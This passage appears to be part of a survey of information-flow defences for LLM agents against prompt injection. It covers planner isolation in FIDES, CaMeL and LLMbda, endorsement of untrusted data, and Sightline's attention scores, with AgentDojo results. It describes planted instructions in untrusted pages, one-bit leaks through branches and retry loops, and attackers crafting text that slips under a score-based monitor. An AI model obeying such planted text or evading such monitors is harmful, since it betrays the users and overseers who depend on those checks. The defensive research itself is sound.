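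This is consistent with Siddiqui and colleagues' claim, which concerns the text of the answer once the label is fixed. A system can avoid the problem by fixing the label before it reads anything untrusted. Siddiqui and colleagues note that an application that knows which label it needs can skip the search and retrieve only documents at or below that label. The ticketing system would then always get the figure that its trusted records support, but it would never benefit from the fan page, even if the refurbishment was real.

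### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Another approach lets an agent use untrusted text without that text determining the agent's actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces one version of this idea to Simon Willison's "dual LLM" proposal of 2023, in which one model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A second model, which can't call tools, reads that text instead.

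In the f-secure LLM system of Wu and colleagues, a planner writes structured steps and a separate program carries them out. A security monitor stores the results and lets the planner see only those derived entirely from trusted sources. For example, if the user asks for a summary of an untrusted file, the planner can request the summary but can't read it or the file. Wu and colleagues prove that an attacker can't influence the sequence of steps, a property adapted from noninterference. The attacker can still influence the data, so a malicious email could make its own summary misleading, but it couldn't add a step that forwards the email to someone else. The researchers report that the system stopped every attack they tested without impeding its function.

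FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, hides a tool's result from the planner only when the result's label would raise the label of the conversation. It stores the result in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass that variable to an isolated model, for instance to summarize three emails, and send the model's output to the user without reading it.

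Some tasks can't work this way because the next step depends on what the text contains. If the user wants a calendar entry only if an email asks for a meeting, the planner has to know whether it does. FIDES allows the isolated model to answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, and a policy may let the planner act on that answer. A yes or no carries at most one bit, which is too little to hold a hidden instruction but can be enough to determine the result. In the variant of the arena example where the venue file lists capacities with the upper tier open and closed, the fan page's answer to "Is the tier open?" determines which capacity the model reports.

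The table gives the percentage of AgentDojo tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed without an attack. "Variables only" is a version of the planner that hides untrusted results and cannot inspect them.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Variables only, with checks | 48.0 | 44.0 | 56.3 | 35.2 |
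| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With checks, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent on average, and 16 points more when both used o1, an OpenAI reasoning model. FIDES did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks. The policy there allowed many tools even in untrusted contexts, so the checks didn't reduce the number of tasks the basic agent completed, but FIDES still had to handle variables correctly. Except for the basic agent on travel tasks, both completed far fewer tasks than an agent without checks.

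With the checks, no planted instructions succeeded against either agent, once Costa and colleagues had removed cases that the benchmark had counted wrongly. Without the checks, 152 succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. Labeling was easier in this test than it would be in practice, because the researchers marked as untrusted exactly those kinds of data that at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted. They also didn't use the restricted answers in these experiments, so the results don't show how safe that exception is.

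### Influence through decisions

A system can track every piece of copied data and still miss influence that passes through a decision. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which covers direct flows of confidential data but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. They consider full noninterference too restrictive, since an agent that had read anything confidential could hardly use a tool with public effects. (Garby and colleagues nevertheless credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem for its particular agent loop.)

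CaMeL goes further than FIDES in one respect, because its planning model writes a program and an interpreter tracks labels as the program runs. But it misses leaks through branches that the program doesn't take, as in the customer's balance example. Garby and colleagues also found that the policy's decision to block a program can reveal one bit of a secret, and that an ordinary retry loop around the interpreter lets a program repeat this leak many times. CaMeL has no soundness proof comparable to that of FIDES. It completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks turned on.

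Garby and colleagues instead propose LLMbda, a small programming language in which every value has a label and every step of a computation passes labels on. The conversation with the model also has a label, the join of the labels of all the messages sent. A program can copy a conversation for a temporary task or clear it, so programmers can build the separation between models themselves instead of using a fixed arrangement.

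The researchers prove noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that run code written by a model. They checked the proof in Lean, along with the interpreter that calls the model. The theorem does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. It is about labels, so it also can't show that the company was right to trust the venue file.

With its own checks on, their agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. It resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. This is good evidence that a strong guarantee doesn't have to reduce task completion as much as it does in CaMeL, although it comes from a single part of the benchmark.

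### Endorsing untrusted data

Each of these systems needs a way to accept untrusted information. Otherwise, the fan page could never be used to correct an outdated file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines endorsement as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. The equivalent for confidential data is declassification, which permits a specified release. Confirming the 9,100 seats with the arena by phone would be a reason to endorse the figure.

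In LLMbda, endorsement is a separate instruction in the program, so a reviewer can find every use of it. Endorsement can change how much the system trusts a value without weakening the protection of secrets. In Kravchenko and colleagues' system, endorsement is narrower: a person, a fixed rule or another model may approve one exact action, such as setting the capacity of the Halden Arena to 9,100. The approval doesn't change the label of the page or the conversation, and the agent can't reuse it for another action.

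Their system can also send a temporary copy of the agent to read an untrusted document. The copy returns an answer from a fixed list, and the original agent's label does not change. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which the copy may use tools, subject to its own rising label. But a hijacked copy can still choose a false answer from the list, so Kravchenko and colleagues separate the decision to trust the answer from the check that it has the right form. Across 6,600 test runs, their agents completed 64.2–91% of tasks, and no attacks succeeded in the 1,320 runs that tested the protections.

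Permissive label propagation allows a more informal kind of endorsement. If an untrusted page suggests a fix for a computer problem and the IT department repeats it, the department's message is enough to produce the answer, so the answer can get a trusted label. Siddiqui and colleagues see this as an advantage, but the endorsement is reliable only if the department checked the fix first. If a colleague had copied 9,100 from the fan page into the venue file, the system would treat the figure as trusted even though nobody had verified it.

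### Can a score justify a more trusted label?

Xu and colleagues' system, Sightline, removes labels without writing a new answer. It measures how much each attention head attends to an input when the model writes the output, and a classifier trained on labeled examples combines these measurements into a score. If the score is low enough, Sightline treats the input as not having influenced the output and drops the input's label.

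Xu and colleagues prove that low attention can't rule out influence. In one of their constructed examples, a head gives an input only about two billionths of its attention, yet changing the input would change the answer. Gradient measures such as Geometric Information Flow have a similar problem when the model is confident. Xu and colleagues therefore use conformal prediction to offer a statistical guarantee instead.

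Suppose they have 999 groups of related repositories and draw from each one input that actually reached an output. To miss at most 1% of such inputs, they set the threshold at the tenth-lowest of the 999 scores and drop the label of any input that scores below it. If a new input that reaches the output comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,000.

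With this setting, Sightline removed 43.9–65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model, while missing about 1% of the real flows. The best competing method for each model removed 22.4–37.7%. With a Qwen3-8B agent on AgentDojo and a permitted miss rate of 5%, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and a policy that blocked untrusted actions stopped all 34 attack actions. These results concern labels, so they don't show how many more tasks the agent would complete.

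Finding no misses in 34 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%. More importantly, the guarantee assumes that new inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. An attacker has good reason to break that assumption by looking for text that influences the model but still gets a low score. Even an attacker who could only try random variations, each with a 1% chance of escaping notice, would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

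It is also unclear what counts as a miss, because the reference labels came from language models that checked the output for visible signs of an input. If the fan page caused the assistant to leave out a warning, those models might well have detected no sign of it.

Researchers disagree about how strict labels should be. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing strict labels with soft ones that estimate how much information an output carries from each labeled source. This could prevent one irrelevant page from blocking an agent's work. Strict rules can also be risky, because people who have to approve every blocked action may stop reading what they approve. By contrast, *Agent libOS* (2026) uses classifiers only to block an action or refer it to someone else, never to permit one. Kravchenko and colleagues also keep their labels strictly conservative, though they would accept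 more permissive ones from a sound method.

Relying on scores is harder to justify when an attacker can choose the text and the action is hard to undo. An average error rate is a poor guide to performance on the worst input someone could write, which is the input a security label is supposed to guard against. For an internal search tool or a draft that a person will read anyway, a known rate of mistakes may be acceptable if tolerating it makes the assistant more useful. The same goes for software analysis, where nobody may be trying to deceive the tool.

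A score can also help without deciding the label. Detectors such as NeuroTaint can raise an alarm, and a false alarm then wastes time but does not weaken security. The system can use a score to estimate when the trusted documents are probably sufficient, and then write a new answer from those documents alone. In the arena case, that answer would be "8,400". The company would see from the difference that 9,100 depended on the fan page, and someone could phone the arena before the ticketing system put another 700 seats on sale.
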